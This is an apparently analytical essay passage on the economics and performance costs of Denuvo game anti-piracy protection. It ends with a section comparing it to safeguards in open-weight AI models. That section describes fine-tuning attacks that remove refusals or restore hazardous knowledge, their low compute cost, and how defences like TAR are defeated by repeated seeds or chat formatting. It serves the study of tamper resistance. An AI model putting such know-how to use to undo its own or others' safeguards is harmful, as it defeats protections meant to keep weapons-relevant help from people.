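Irdeto's loss figure of $21,336,283 is 355,664 downloads multiplied by the full price of $59.99, which treats every download as a lost sale. The text of the press release calls the loss potential, but the headline does not. DSOGaming replied that many downloaders would never have bought the game, and that others use a pirated copy as a demo and then pay. If one downloader in ten would have bought it, the loss would be $2.1 million. Irdeto counted only BitTorrent downloads, so it missed people who got the game in other ways, but they are unlikely to make up for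 a tenfold error.

Counting every illegal download as a lost sale gives an absurd figure for the whole market. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) cites an estimate by the data company Tru Optik that people illegally downloaded 2.4 billion games in 2014, nearly all of them probably for PC. At $59.99 each, those downloads would be worth $144 billion, while PC Gamer puts the entire PC games market's revenue at $30 billion. Even at $12.50 each, the supposed losses would equal that revenue. Many people who download dozens of games would buy only a few if they had to pay.

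One can reconcile download counts with revenue losses if one knows how many copies a game would have sold. If Irdeto's sports game had been on course to sell 500,000 copies on PC, a 20 percent loss would be 100,000 copies, or $6 million, and about 28 percent of the downloads would have replaced a sale. The full $21.3 million would be 20 percent of the game's revenue only if the game had been on course to sell almost 1.8 million copies.

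By October 2024 Denuvo had a better source. According to GamesRadar+, its product manager Andreas Ullmann cited a new study suggesting that piracy can take about 20 percent of a game's revenue, and said that publishers with budgets in the hundreds of millions want "insurance". The figure matches Volckmann's estimate for a game cracked very early. The typical game in his sample lost almost nothing, because its protection lasted. This finding favours Denuvo more than the 20 percent figure alone, provided its protection keeps lasting that long.

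### The European Commission's study

The best-known evidence to the contrary is *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015), a study by the consultancy Ecorys for the European Commission. It analysed a survey of nearly 30,000 internet users in six countries about their legal and illegal use of music, films, books and games. The study found no robust evidence that piracy reduces sales, except for recent top films. For games, it estimated that every 100 illegal downloads or streams led to 24 additional legal transactions.

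The Commission paid 360,000 euros for the study but did not publish it. TorrentFreak's *EU Piracy Report Suppression Raises Questions Over Transparency* reports that it became public only after Julia Reda, a Member of the European Parliament, obtained a copy. This made the study famous, and people have often cited it as proof that piracy is harmless or even helps game sales. Saizaku, for instance, argued that the study would surely have detected a 20 percent loss.

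People who love games buy more of them and also pirate more of them, so buying and pirating go together even if piracy reduces sales. When van der Ende and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking respondents how interested they were in each kind of content, piracy still appeared to increase sales of every kind, and statistical tests showed that the correction was inadequate. They then used instrumental variables, which change how much a person pirates but have no other connection to how much they buy. The candidates they tested included familiarity with internet terms and moral attitudes to questionable behaviour unrelated to the internet.

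Good instruments are hard to find. Someone who knows many internet terms probably also spends more time at a computer, plays more games and buys more of them. If so, the bias returns, and piracy again seems to increase sales. The 24 percent figure comes from this method and has a large margin of error. In a passage that ISFE quotes, van der Ende and colleagues warn that "not too much significance should be attached" to their displacement rates. They add that the lack of robust evidence does not mean that piracy has no effect.

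ISFE also complained that the researchers had ignored the variety of ways in which people now pay for games and had not properly engaged with publishers. It argued that they had overlooked the role of protection technology and online multiplayer in helping to make legal copies more attractive than illegal ones. The researchers' own explanation was that publishers convert pirates into customers by offering paying players extra levels and bonuses. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is needed if the 24 percent is mostly noise.

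ISFE disputed the study by citing a 2016 literature review by Danaher and colleagues, in which 22 of 25 studies found that piracy reduces producers' revenue. Few of those studies can have been about games, because van der Ende and colleagues knew of only one earlier study on illegal game downloads, by Bastard and colleagues in 2012, which also found a positive effect. So there was hardly any research on games before Volckmann, and the little there was weakly suggested that piracy helps sales.

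The result for recent top films is more relevant to Denuvo than the result for games. The researchers asked people which of 100 popular films from the last three years they had seen, and how. They compared each person's behaviour across years to control for lasting differences in how much people like films. Every ten illegal first viewings replaced four legal ones. The total loss was only about 5 percent of sales, because there were few illegal viewings compared with legal ones. At the same rate of displacement, a game would lose 20 percent of its sales if 50 copies were pirated for every 100 that would otherwise have sold, which is a lot but not implausible for a PC game.

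A new big-budget game has more in common with a recent top film than with the average game in the survey, which covered console and PC games of every age. When asked what they would have paid for the last game they pirated, 55 percent of respondents said at least the market price. For Germany, however, those prices were around 5 to 7 euros, roughly a tenth of what a major new game costs. Most of these people might have paid 6 euros for an old game but never have considered paying 60 for a new one.

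The survey was also too early to measure what a few weeks without a pirated copy are worth. It took place in September and October 2014, just as the first Denuvo game came out, when pirates could normally get a big PC game on release day. Volckmann studied the value of such a delay directly, and his results are compatible with little or no displacement for games in general. His estimate deserves far more weight than the survey on the value of Denuvo at launch, even if the true figure for a release-day crack is nearer 10 percent than 20.

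### Games with a bypass on release day

Volckmann's data end in 2022, three years before the first hypervisor bypass. His estimates of the loss from a crack at a given time may still be about right, since they depend on how buyers behave. But the revenue that Denuvo protects also depends on how long it lasts, so his estimates of that are out of date. If pirates have a working copy on the first day, a game does not get twelve weeks of protection or the 20 percent gain that comes with it.

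Some players refuse to use a bypass, however, so the loss depends on how many potential pirates accept one. If $b$ is the share who do, and the rest wait for a full crack at time $T$, the total loss is

$$b \times L(0) + (1 - b) \times L(T)$$

Phantom Blade Zero had a bypass on release day and a full crack by day 25. For a crack on day 25, the curve gives a revenue loss of 8.8 percent.

| Share who accept the bypass | Total loss | Revenue still protected |
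|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| A quarter | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| Half | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| All | 20% | 0% |

Nobody appears to have measured this share, and it could change quickly. It would rise if bypasses became easier to use, and it might collapse after a serious malware incident.

There seems to be no comparable estimate yet of lost sales for the games of 2026. DSOGaming called the full crack of Requiem a huge blow to Irdeto and Denuvo, but did not say whether it affected the game's sales. A bypassed game's sales figures alone would not show whether piracy reduced them, because no one knows how well the game would have sold without the bypass.

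The year's events should still allow a much better test than Volckmann had. His sample lacked release-day bypasses, and these seem to have stopped for a while in the autumn for reasons unrelated to any game's sales. A researcher could compare the early sales of games released just before, during and after that interruption. The result would probably understate the revenue lost to a full crack on release day, since some pirates refuse to use a bypass, but the researcher would no longer have to assume that first-day buyers behave like those who buy weeks later.

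## What the protection costs in fees, performance and access

A publisher gives up some of the revenue that a delay saves, because it has to pay Denuvo and loses sales from people who refuse to buy a protected game. Buyers are also worse off, because protected code can run slowly and the game depends on Denuvo's servers.

### What publishers pay

Denuvo keeps its prices secret. The most detailed evidence comes from Crytek, the studio behind the Crysis games. In October 2020 a ransomware gang called Egregor published some of Crytek's internal documents, including what appears to be a contract with Denuvo for two remastered Crysis games. TechSpot lists these charges for each game:

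- €140,000 for the first 12 months on sale, in payments of €60,000 and €80,000.
- €2,000 for each further month, if Crytek wants to continue.
- A single payment of €60,000 if the game reaches 500,000 sales or first-time activations.
- A single payment of €10,000 for every additional platform that sells the game.
- €0.40 for each first-time activation on WeGame, a Chinese store.

At exactly 500,000 copies on one store, the first year would cost €200,000, or 40 cents a copy. According to DSOGaming, the €140,000 would fall to €126,000 if the game came out before 31 March 2021. TechSpot reports that Crytek has 30 days to pay the charge for 500,000 copies, but an article reposted in the forum thread *Crysis Remastered* says the charge applies only to games that reach that number within 30 days. The same article says Denuvo also watches for pirated copies of the game.

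PCGamesN's *Why are PC developers removing Denuvo from their games?* (2026) reports a later price, from Amazon's marketplace for cloud software, of $25,000 a month plus $0.50 per activation. The Rossmann Group wiki, which documents practices it considers unfair to consumers, gives the same figures but warns that they may not apply to every customer. Irdeto has since changed the listing, AWS Marketplace's *Denuvo Anti-Piracy*, which now offers only "usage tokens" at $1 each, with no indication of how many a game needs.

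To compare the two price schemes, suppose a game on one store sells 120,000 copies in three months, 150,000 in a year and 160,000 in two years, and each copy activates once.

| | Three months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crytek's contract | €140,000 | €140,000 | €164,000 |
| Former list price | $135,000 | $375,000 | $680,000 |

Denuvo costs about the same for a launch window under Crytek's contract as at the list price, but a second year adds only €24,000 under the contract, compared with $305,000 at the list price. PCGamesN suspects that this change in pricing explains why some publishers kept Denuvo in older games for years and now remove it within months. That is plausible, but one contract and one list price are weak evidence of what most publishers pay.

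### Why protected code can be slow

A game that runs at 60 frames per second has 16.7 milliseconds to prepare each frame. Protected functions take more of this time because, under code virtualization, the processor carries out many real instructions for each virtual one. How much the player notices depends mainly on how often these functions run.

Suppose protection makes a function ten times slower, in line with Collberg and colleagues' estimate, so that it takes 20 microseconds instead of 2. Every run then costs an extra 18 microseconds:

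| How often the function runs | Extra time per frame | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once every few minutes | Almost none | 60 |
| 30 times a second | 0.009 ms | 60 |
| 100 times a frame | 1.8 ms | 54 |
| 500 times a frame | 9 ms | 39 |

Every row uses the same protection, so a developer who picks the wrong function to protect can turn a negligible slowdown into a severe one.

Denuvo's extra work falls on the processor. The processor and the graphics card usually work at the same time, and the slower one sets the frame rate. If the processor needs 8 milliseconds per frame and the graphics card needs 12, another 2 milliseconds of processor work doesn't change the frame rate. If the processor needs 12 and the graphics card needs 8, the same 2 milliseconds lower it from 83 to 71 frames per second. Players with weak processors are therefore affected most, and a test on a fast processor may find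 no effect.

An average frame rate can also hide stutter. If 99 frames take 10 milliseconds each and one takes 60, the average is still 95 frames per second, but the player sees the picture freeze for a moment. A fair test should therefore report the slowest frames as well as the average. It should also include loading times, since Denuvo does much of its work then, and compare the same version of the game with and without protection, on the same computer and in the same scene.

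Outsiders can rarely compare the same version of a game with and without Denuvo. Irdeto usually has the unprotected program file, but pirates want that file. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Denuvo respond to their rep for tanking games* (2024), Ullmann, Denuvo's product manager, said the company probably couldn't give it to testers even with the publisher's permission. Most testers have to use pirated copies or compare versions from before and after the publisher removed Denuvo, which usually differ in other ways too.

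### Performance tests

Steeve Huin, who ran Irdeto's video games business, said in 2023 that Denuvo had "no perceptible impact on gameplay", according to PC Gamer's *Denuvo plans to offer independent benchmarks*. He objected that critics compare versions released months apart, with many bug fixes in between. Irdeto hoped to give journalists matching versions of games with and without Denuvo within a few months, but in October 2024 Ullmann was still only considering whether to invite testers to the company's office in Salzburg.

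The test that comes closest to being fair supports Irdeto on frame rates. PC Gamer hired a tester called Durante to run Final Fantasy 15 with and without Denuvo. Palumbo's *Tekken 7 Director Says Denuvo DRM Is Causing Performance Issues* dates the test to March 2018. Durante found no effect on the frame rate, but loading may have taken about 6.7 percent longer, which would add four seconds to a one-minute load. Ullmann cites an analysis of Hogwarts Legacy that also found no effect. These results show that a game can use Denuvo without losing frame rate, but not that every developer achieves this.

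The puzzle game Rime performed worse in 2017, though it is unclear by how much. A cracker called Baldman wrote that the game triggered Denuvo's checks 300,000 times while starting up and loading, compared with about 1,000 times in other games. During play, it triggered them 10 to 30 times a second instead of once or twice every several minutes, according to PC Gamer's *Rime will drop Denuvo after crackers bypass it in just five days*. GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo denies claims of Rime slowdown, but publisher removes DRM* gives a total of 2 million after half an hour of play. That increase would require over 900 checks a second, so at least one of these figures is wrong or includes more loading.

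Neither report gives the time per call, so the counts do not show how much the game slowed down. At 18 microseconds each, 300,000 calls would add 5.4 seconds to loading, and 900 calls a second would take up less than 2 percent of each second. Denuvo said its own benchmark had found no difference between the protected and unprotected versions. The game's lead producer, Cody Bradley, acknowledged a "small performance hit" but doubted that it caused the problems players were reporting. His account is probably the most reliable of the three, since he had little reason to invent a fault in his own game.

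Nobody seriously disputes that Denuvo slowed the fighting game Tekken 7. In April 2018 its director, Katsuhiro Harada, wrote that the frame rate dropped when certain moves hit, such as the character Akuma's fireball. He blamed the "encryption program" and said that changing the graphics settings would not help. DSOGaming noted that nearly all previous versions had worked fine. Ullmann has since confirmed that the developers protected the wrong part of the code. Harada published no measurements, but slowdowns on particular moves would be expected if a protected function ran on every hit. The average frame rate over a whole match might barely have changed.

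Resident Evil Village shows how easily testers can blame the wrong software. In July 2021 the technology site Digital Foundry compared a pirated copy with the official one. PC Gamer's *The cracked version of Resident Evil Village runs better, testing confirms* reports that they mostly ran identically, but only the official copy stuttered in combat. Digital Trends describes drops from above 100 frames per second to 40 or below. Digital Foundry's *The stories are true* argued that Capcom owed its paying customers an apology. Many people concluded that Denuvo was to blame.

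Resident Evil Village contained Capcom's own protection as well as Denuvo, and the pirated copy differed from the retail version in both. Denuvo said in PC Gamer's *Capcom promises patch for Resident Evil Village stuttering issue* that it had tested the game with and without its software and found no difference. GameSpot's *Digital Foundry Concludes Resident Evil Village's Anti-Piracy Stuttering Is Fixed Now* reports that Digital Foundry found the stutter gone after Capcom released a patch. Denuvo stayed in the game until April 2023, so it cannot have caused the stutter by itself, though the two protections may have interfered with each other.

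A cracked copy can run faster than a protected one, although Ullmann told Rock Paper Shotgun that it never can, because a crack leaves Denuvo's code running and adds more on top. The pirated copy of Village ran faster in places, even if Capcom's protection was the reason. A crack that writes the missing constants into the program can also skip some of the protected calculations. Ullmann's argument is sounder for bypasses, which leave all of Denuvo's code running.

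Comparisons from before and after a publisher removed Denuvo point in different directions:

- DSOGaming found no improvement in Sniper Ghost Warrior 3.
- Rage 2 ran worse afterwards, according to PC Gamer's *Rage 2 patch removes Denuvo, but performance is worse*. The same patch fixed several crashes.
- Shadow of the Tomb Raider improved slightly at the highest settings and more at lower ones, as DSOGaming found. This fits a cost to the processor, since lower settings relieve the graphics card. But the patch also changed the multiplayer system.
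- Doom: The Dark Ages still averaged 30 frames per second after Denuvo's removal in July 2026, while its minimum fell from 27 to 24, according to a test cited by Onawole (2026), in *Doom*. An expansion came out on the same day. At 30 frames per second the graphics card was probably the limit, which would hide any saving on the processor.

Removing protection cannot by itself make a game slower, so the slowdowns measured in Rage 2 and Doom must come from other changes or measurement error. Differences of that size could also hide a small benefit from removing Denuvo or be mistaken for one.

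The best measurements from 2026 concern one of Denuvo's rivals. That February, Capcom replaced Denuvo in its nearly three-year-old remake of Resident Evil 4 with what testers identified as Enigma Protector, a cheaper product. Digital Foundry compared the new version with the previous one on a computer with a modest processor and a fast graphics card, and the forum user Thick Thighs Save Lives reposted the results. In the opening sequence, the processor handled about 40 percent fewer frames per second, and each frame took an average of 1.9 milliseconds longer. The loss was 20 percent in the first stretch of play and almost nothing in a village full of zombies, where the processor spent more time controlling the zombies than running the protection.

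Most players saw a smaller drop than 40 percent. An extra 1.9 milliseconds per frame can lower the frame rate by 40 percent only if each frame previously took under 3 milliseconds, which is about 350 frames per second. In a scene running at 60 frames per second, the same delay would lower the frame rate by about 10 percent. Results also varied by computer. One person in the forum found only small differences on a faster processor, and none when the graphics card was the limit, while another person's frame rate fell from nearly 100 frames per second to 80. FluffyQuack, who makes mods for the game, measured up to 20 percent better performance with Denuvo than with Enigma, according to Notebookcheck's *Resident Evil 4 PC Remake DRM swap tanks FPS and reviews*.

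Kotaku's *Resident Evil 4 Remake Slammed On Steam For New DRM* reports that the share of positive Steam reviews fell from a peak of 96 percent to 82 percent. Capcom removed Enigma as well in March, according to DSOGaming, so it has released the game with Denuvo, with Enigma and with neither. Testing all three versions on one computer would be fairer to Denuvo than most of the comparisons people have used against it.

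A comparison of two pirated copies of Resident Evil Requiem is weaker evidence. The fully cracked copy ran about 5 percent faster than the bypassed one and used 1.5 to 2 gigabytes less video memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil*. One person tested them on one computer. The bypassed copy ran both Denuvo and a hypervisor, so the 5 percent includes the slowdown from both. There is also no obvious reason for protecting program code to take gigabytes of video memory, which suggests that the copies differed in some other way. A reader of the article pointed out that they were different builds.

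Denuvo protects 60 to 70 games a year, and Ullmann concedes a real slowdown in at most a handful of games in total. Serious cases may be as rare as he says, but a smaller loss, such as 3 percent on older processors, could easily go unnoticed. Players discovered the famous cases because the stutter was obvious, and nobody has published a fair test of most protected games.

### Activation limits and server failures

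A buyer can also lose access to the game. In February 2026 a tester for Tom's Hardware's *Testing CPU scaling in Resident Evil Requiem* planned to run the game on about 35 processors. Denuvo allowed five computers within 24 hours and counted each new processor as another computer, so the tester tested only 13 before the article was due. Testing all 35 at five a day would have taken a week.

Few buyers own five gaming computers, but buyers can still use up their activations without knowing it. Tom's Hardware could not establish which changes require a new ticket. Some users blame updates to Windows or the graphics driver, while others blame switching between versions of Proton, the software that runs Windows games on Linux. The game doesn't warn buyers before a change that will lock them out for a day.

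Players without a reliable connection can lose access to a game. According to Wombatech, a copy of the reference site PCGamingWiki, the game must periodically renew its offline licence online, which players of some games can do through a support page. Stores do not explain this requirement clearly, so a buyer who spends long periods offline may discover it only when the game will not start. Crytek warned buyers in its licence for Crysis Remastered that Denuvo might limit the number of installations and require a connection at first launch, but few people read such a licence before paying.

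Legitimate copies have also failed through no fault of the buyer. PC Gamer reported that one of Denuvo's internet domains went down one weekend and games including Guardians of the Galaxy and Persona 4 Golden would not launch. When Intel released its Alder Lake processors, copy protection made many games unplayable on them.

If Denuvo's servers closed for good, copies with a valid ticket might continue to work for a while, but nobody could activate a game on a new computer. Tom's Hardware warns that this could make many single-player games unusable and hard to archive. Something similar has already happened with Microsoft's Games for Windows Live. Five Capcom games that depended on it had been unplayable on Steam for over 600 days when PC Gamer wrote about Irdeto's planned tests. A publisher can prevent this by removing Denuvo before the servers close, so the risk is greatest for games whose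 publisher has gone out of business or no longer updates them.

People with a fully cracked copy have none of these problems. Paying customers bear most of the burden, and a publisher that considers only its revenue will ignore it unless enough of them stop buying.

### When the protection pays

Protection pays if the revenue it can be expected to save is greater than the fee plus the sales lost to people who avoid it:

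$$p \times s \times R > F + x \times R$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the protection holds through the launch window, $s$ is the share of revenue it then saves, $R$ is the game's revenue without piracy or Denuvo, $F$ is the fee, and $x$ is the share of revenue lost because some people refuse to buy a game with Denuvo.

For a game with $R$ = €5 million and, from Volckmann's estimate of displacement, $s$ = 0.19, successful protection saves €950,000. At Crytek's fee of €140,000, the protection needs a 15 percent chance of holding to break even (140,000 ÷ 950,000), if nobody refuses to buy the game over Denuvo. The required chance rises to 20 percent if refusals reduce revenue by 1 percent, 41 percent if they reduce it by 5 percent, and 67 percent if they reduce it by 10 percent. If refusals reduce revenue by more than about 16 percent, Denuvo loses money even if nobody ever cracks it.

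Protection often holds for only part of the launch window. The next table covers a game cracked after 25 days, as Phantom Blade Zero was. It uses the loss curve from the previous section and an assumed refusal cost of 1 percent of revenue, or €50,000.

| Outcome | Revenue saved | Fee and refusals | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pirated copy in the launch window | €950,000 | €190,000 | €760,000 |
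| Crack after 25 days, no bypass | €534,000 | €190,000 | €344,000 |
| Crack after 25 days, and half of potential pirates accept a bypass on release day | €267,000 | €190,000 | €77,000 |
| Crack on release day | €0 | €190,000 | −€190,000 |

For this game, a delay of less than four weeks earns back almost three times what Denuvo costs. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, buying Denuvo can be sensible even when a quick crack is quite likely. But the profit disappears if almost two thirds of potential pirates accept a bypass on the first day. If 5 percent refuse it, the third outcome would be a loss of €123,000.

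The result depends most on how much revenue a release-day crack takes and how many buyers refuse protected games, the two numbers publishers know least about. If a crack takes only 10 percent of revenue, as it might if early buyers are loyal fans, the required chance of success roughly doubles, from 20 to 38 percent. PCGamesN believes the buyers who refuse are a vocal minority too small to matter, but cites no figures.

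Smaller games have more trouble covering a fixed fee. If Denuvo has a 50 percent chance of success and 1 percent of customers refuse to buy a game that uses it, the game needs about €1.65 million in revenue to justify a €140,000 fee. Ullmann suspects that smaller developers avoid Denuvo because they fear a hostile reaction from players, but the fee alone would be enough reason for many of them.

### When to remove it

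After launch, the publisher has to decide whether another month of protection is worth the monthly fee. If nobody has cracked the game yet, removing Denuvo would expose that month's sales to piracy but win back the people who refuse to buy with it. With displacement at 19 percent and refusals at 1 percent, keeping it saves 18 percent of the month's revenue. The same curve gives these amounts for the €5 million game:

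| Month after release | Revenue | Saved by keeping Denuvo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €425,000 | €77,000 |
| 4 | €156,000 | €28,000 |
| 5 | €57,000 | €10,000 |
| 6 | €21,000 | €3,800 |
| 7 | €8,000 | €1,400 |

If Denuvo costs $25,000 a month plus activation fees, and a dollar is treated as a euro, the fourth month roughly breaks even and the publisher should remove Denuvo after that. At €2,000 a month, Denuvo is worth keeping for six months. Under Crytek's contract, the publisher has already paid for the first year and would save no fee by removing it earlier.

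Real games often sell better later than this curve implies, so a publisher should use its own sales figures. If it earns $30 from each copy, Denuvo's higher price is worth paying above about 5,100 copies a month. If discounts reduce that to $15, it needs about 11,400. Ullmann disputes Volckmann's advice to remove Denuvo after three months, because Volckmann did not know the prices and so could not calculate when it stops paying for itself. Ullmann has a point, since a low enough fee can justify keeping the protection for longer, but no fee is worth paying if there is no revenue left to save.

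A full crack normally ends the case for keeping Denuvo, because it then protects almost no revenue while the fees and the inconvenience to buyers continue. Grey Box, the publisher of Rime, had promised to remove Denuvo if anyone cracked it, and did so after crackers broke it in five days. Bradley had expected it to last two or three weeks. IO Interactive released 007 First Light in May 2026, crackers broke it in June, and the studio removed Denuvo in July, according to DSOGaming.

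| Game | PC release | Pirated copy | Denuvo removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rime | 2017 | Five days after release | Soon after the crack |
| Resident Evil Village | 2021 | By July 2021 | April 2023 |
| Final Fantasy 16 | 2024 | – | March 2025 |
| Just Cause 3 | 2015 | By August 2016 | December 2025 |
| Resident Evil 4 | 2023 | Before removal | February 2026 |
| Doom: The Dark Ages | 2025 | Before removal | July 2026 |
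| 007 First Light | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |

PCGamesN also counts Doom Eternal, whose developer removed Denuvo Anti-Cheat in 2020 after complaints. That software targets cheating, so its removal is not evidence about the value of delaying piracy.

Some publishers wait much longer than this calculation suggests. Capcom kept Denuvo in Village for almost two years after a pirated copy appeared. That would be cheap if the renewal fee were as low as Crytek's, and the protection could still keep pirates from getting later updates and expansions. Removing Denuvo also takes some work, because the studio has to build and test a new version. A studio that is already preparing a large update can remove Denuvo in the same release, as id Software did with the expansion for Doom: The Dark Ages.

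## How long safeguards last in released AI models

A game's publisher decides when to remove Denuvo, but when a developer releases an AI model for anyone to download, users can remove much of its protection themselves, in some cases for a few dollars' worth of computing. How long this takes depends on what the developer is trying to protect.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. The developer finds the parameters by training, which adjusts them many times to improve the predictions. Nearly everything valuable or dangerous about a model is in its parameters. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines can have three separate aims. It may want to keep the parameters secret, so that nobody can copy the model. It may want the model to keep refusing certain requests, such as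 for help with a biological weapon. Or it may want the model to lack the dangerous capability, so that it would be little help with a weapon even if it stopped refusing.

An open-weight release ends secrecy at once, because the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then work offline, for as long as they like, to remove the model's refusals or add a missing capability. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with closed models, whose developers can monitor use, block accounts and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download over 3 million times a month. Filters that screen requests and answers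 don't help, since users can run the model without them.

The distinction between cracks and bypasses in games also applies to AI models. A crack of a model is an altered copy that no longer refuses requests, or that has gained a capability the developer left out. A bypass leaves the parameters unchanged. For example, the user may find a prompt that gets past the refusals, or give the model a textbook containing the knowledge it lacks.

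### Keeping the parameters secret

A developer who wants to keep a model's parameters secret while it runs on the user's machine has the same problem as Denuvo, because the processor normally needs the parameters in readable form.

Casper and colleagues discuss several ways around this. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure hardware, much as a ticket ties a game to one computer, but few users have such hardware. Another method uses a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and current language models have billions. With split deployment, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server. This resembles the damage formula with the missing number, except that the server does that part of the calculation itself and never sends the number.

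An attacker can still try to infer the hidden part from its inputs and outputs. If a hidden layer multiplies its input by a secret number, and the attacker sends 2 and receives 14, the secret is 7. A real layer contains far more numbers and takes many more queries, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model. Researchers do not yet know how quickly reconstruction gets harder as the developer hides more of the model.

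### Steps, tokens and dollars

Most attacks on open-weight models use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make that text more likely. Tamper resistance is how much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand. Researchers measure it in training steps, amount of training data, computing cost or, rarely, an expert's working time.

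Training steps are the most common unit and probably the least informative. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models with batches of 16 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or 32,768 tokens per step. With 64 passages per batch, the same text would take a quarter as many steps but about the same amount of computation. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a token of well-chosen text may teach a model more than a token of irrelevant text. The amount of computation is easier to compare between models, but it leaves out the work of collecting the data and finding settings that succeed.

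None of these units measures calendar time. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone may break into that safe the night it is delivered, or nobody may touch it for decades. Similarly, a safeguard that withstands 1,000 training steps lasts until someone with the right data decides to run more.

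The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* is easy to convert. It used 305 million tokens, which is about 9,300 steps, and took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 graphics processors. That is 34 processor-hours. If renting one costs $3 an hour, an assumed price, the attack cost about $100. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts it at about $200, which implies nearly $6 an hour. At the same speed and the lower price, shorter attacks would cost:

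| Steps | Time on two processors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 minutes | $0.55 |
| 500 | 55 minutes | $5.50 |
| 9,300 | 17 hours | $102 |

With eight processors, the longest attack might take a little over 4 hours at the same cost. An attacker who has to search for good settings would pay more, about $220 for forty attempts of 500 steps each.

The safeguard was still holding when the researchers stopped, so the 17 hours are only a lower limit on the time needed to break it, as with a game that nobody has cracked by the end of the record. The developers had trained the model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used.

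Falling prices give one way to turn a computing cost into years. If an attack costs $C$ today, an attacker has a budget of $B$, and costs fall by a factor of $g$ each year, the attack becomes affordable after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. The forum post uses estimates by the research group Epoch that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper a year for the same performance, and that better methods cut the computing needed by a further factor of 3, or 4.2 in total. An attack that costs $100,000 today would then come within a $10,000 budget in 6.8 years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster one. The faster rate is more doubtful here, because the estimate concerns training new models, and better methods may not make an old model much cheaper to alter. An attack that costs $200 is within the budget already.

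### Making safeguards hard to undo

A few fine-tuning steps undo ordinary refusal training. In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) presented Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the first method that seemed to do much better.

TAR first scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous material. Then it rehearses the attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on such material for 64 steps, measures how much of the dangerous knowledge has come back, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. It does this 750 times while also trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In symbols, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize

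$$\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta)$$

The left-hand term is small when the simulated attacks fail on average, and the right-hand term is small when the model still performs well on harmless text. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

The developers measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent. They ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, normally of 500 steps, on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

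| Accuracy (percent) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR after attacks, on average | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| RMU, an earlier method, after attacks | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |

The protection also lowered the model's average score on questions about other subjects by 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get past refusals succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the undefended model.

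Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the biosecurity attacks on the published TAR model, using the developers' own code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. The best run of each attack recovered more than 60 percent accuracy, close to the level of the undefended model. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. An attacker can keep the best result, so an average over many attacks is a poor measure of security. If each attempt has a one in five chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 67 percent in five attempts and 89 percent in ten.

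The model had apparently kept the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on material that TAR was not meant to remove also brought back most of the lost accuracy. Qi and colleagues raised an earlier version's score from about 25 percent to over 45 percent just by formatting the questions as a chat. They found similar weaknesses in another defence, RepNoise.

Researchers have since proposed many more defences of this kind. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen and divides them into two strategies. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The others let it learn that behaviour, but are meant to make it lose its general abilities as it does. Insomniac did something similar with Spyro, which kept running after a cracker changed it but slowly became unplayable.

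All fifteen defences are designed to withstand an attack of limited size, but an attacker can train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of them on four models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defended models ended up within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout, and some other models became harmful only as they lost ability. The defences usually delayed an attack that would take hours at most on rented hardware, if its cost was close to that in the table above.

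*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests what a determined attacker could achieve in the worst case. It counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its other abilities, with a loss of at most 10 percent on a general knowledge test. The researchers searched for the best settings of nine attacks on 21 models, five of which had extra defences. Every model reached at least 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model.

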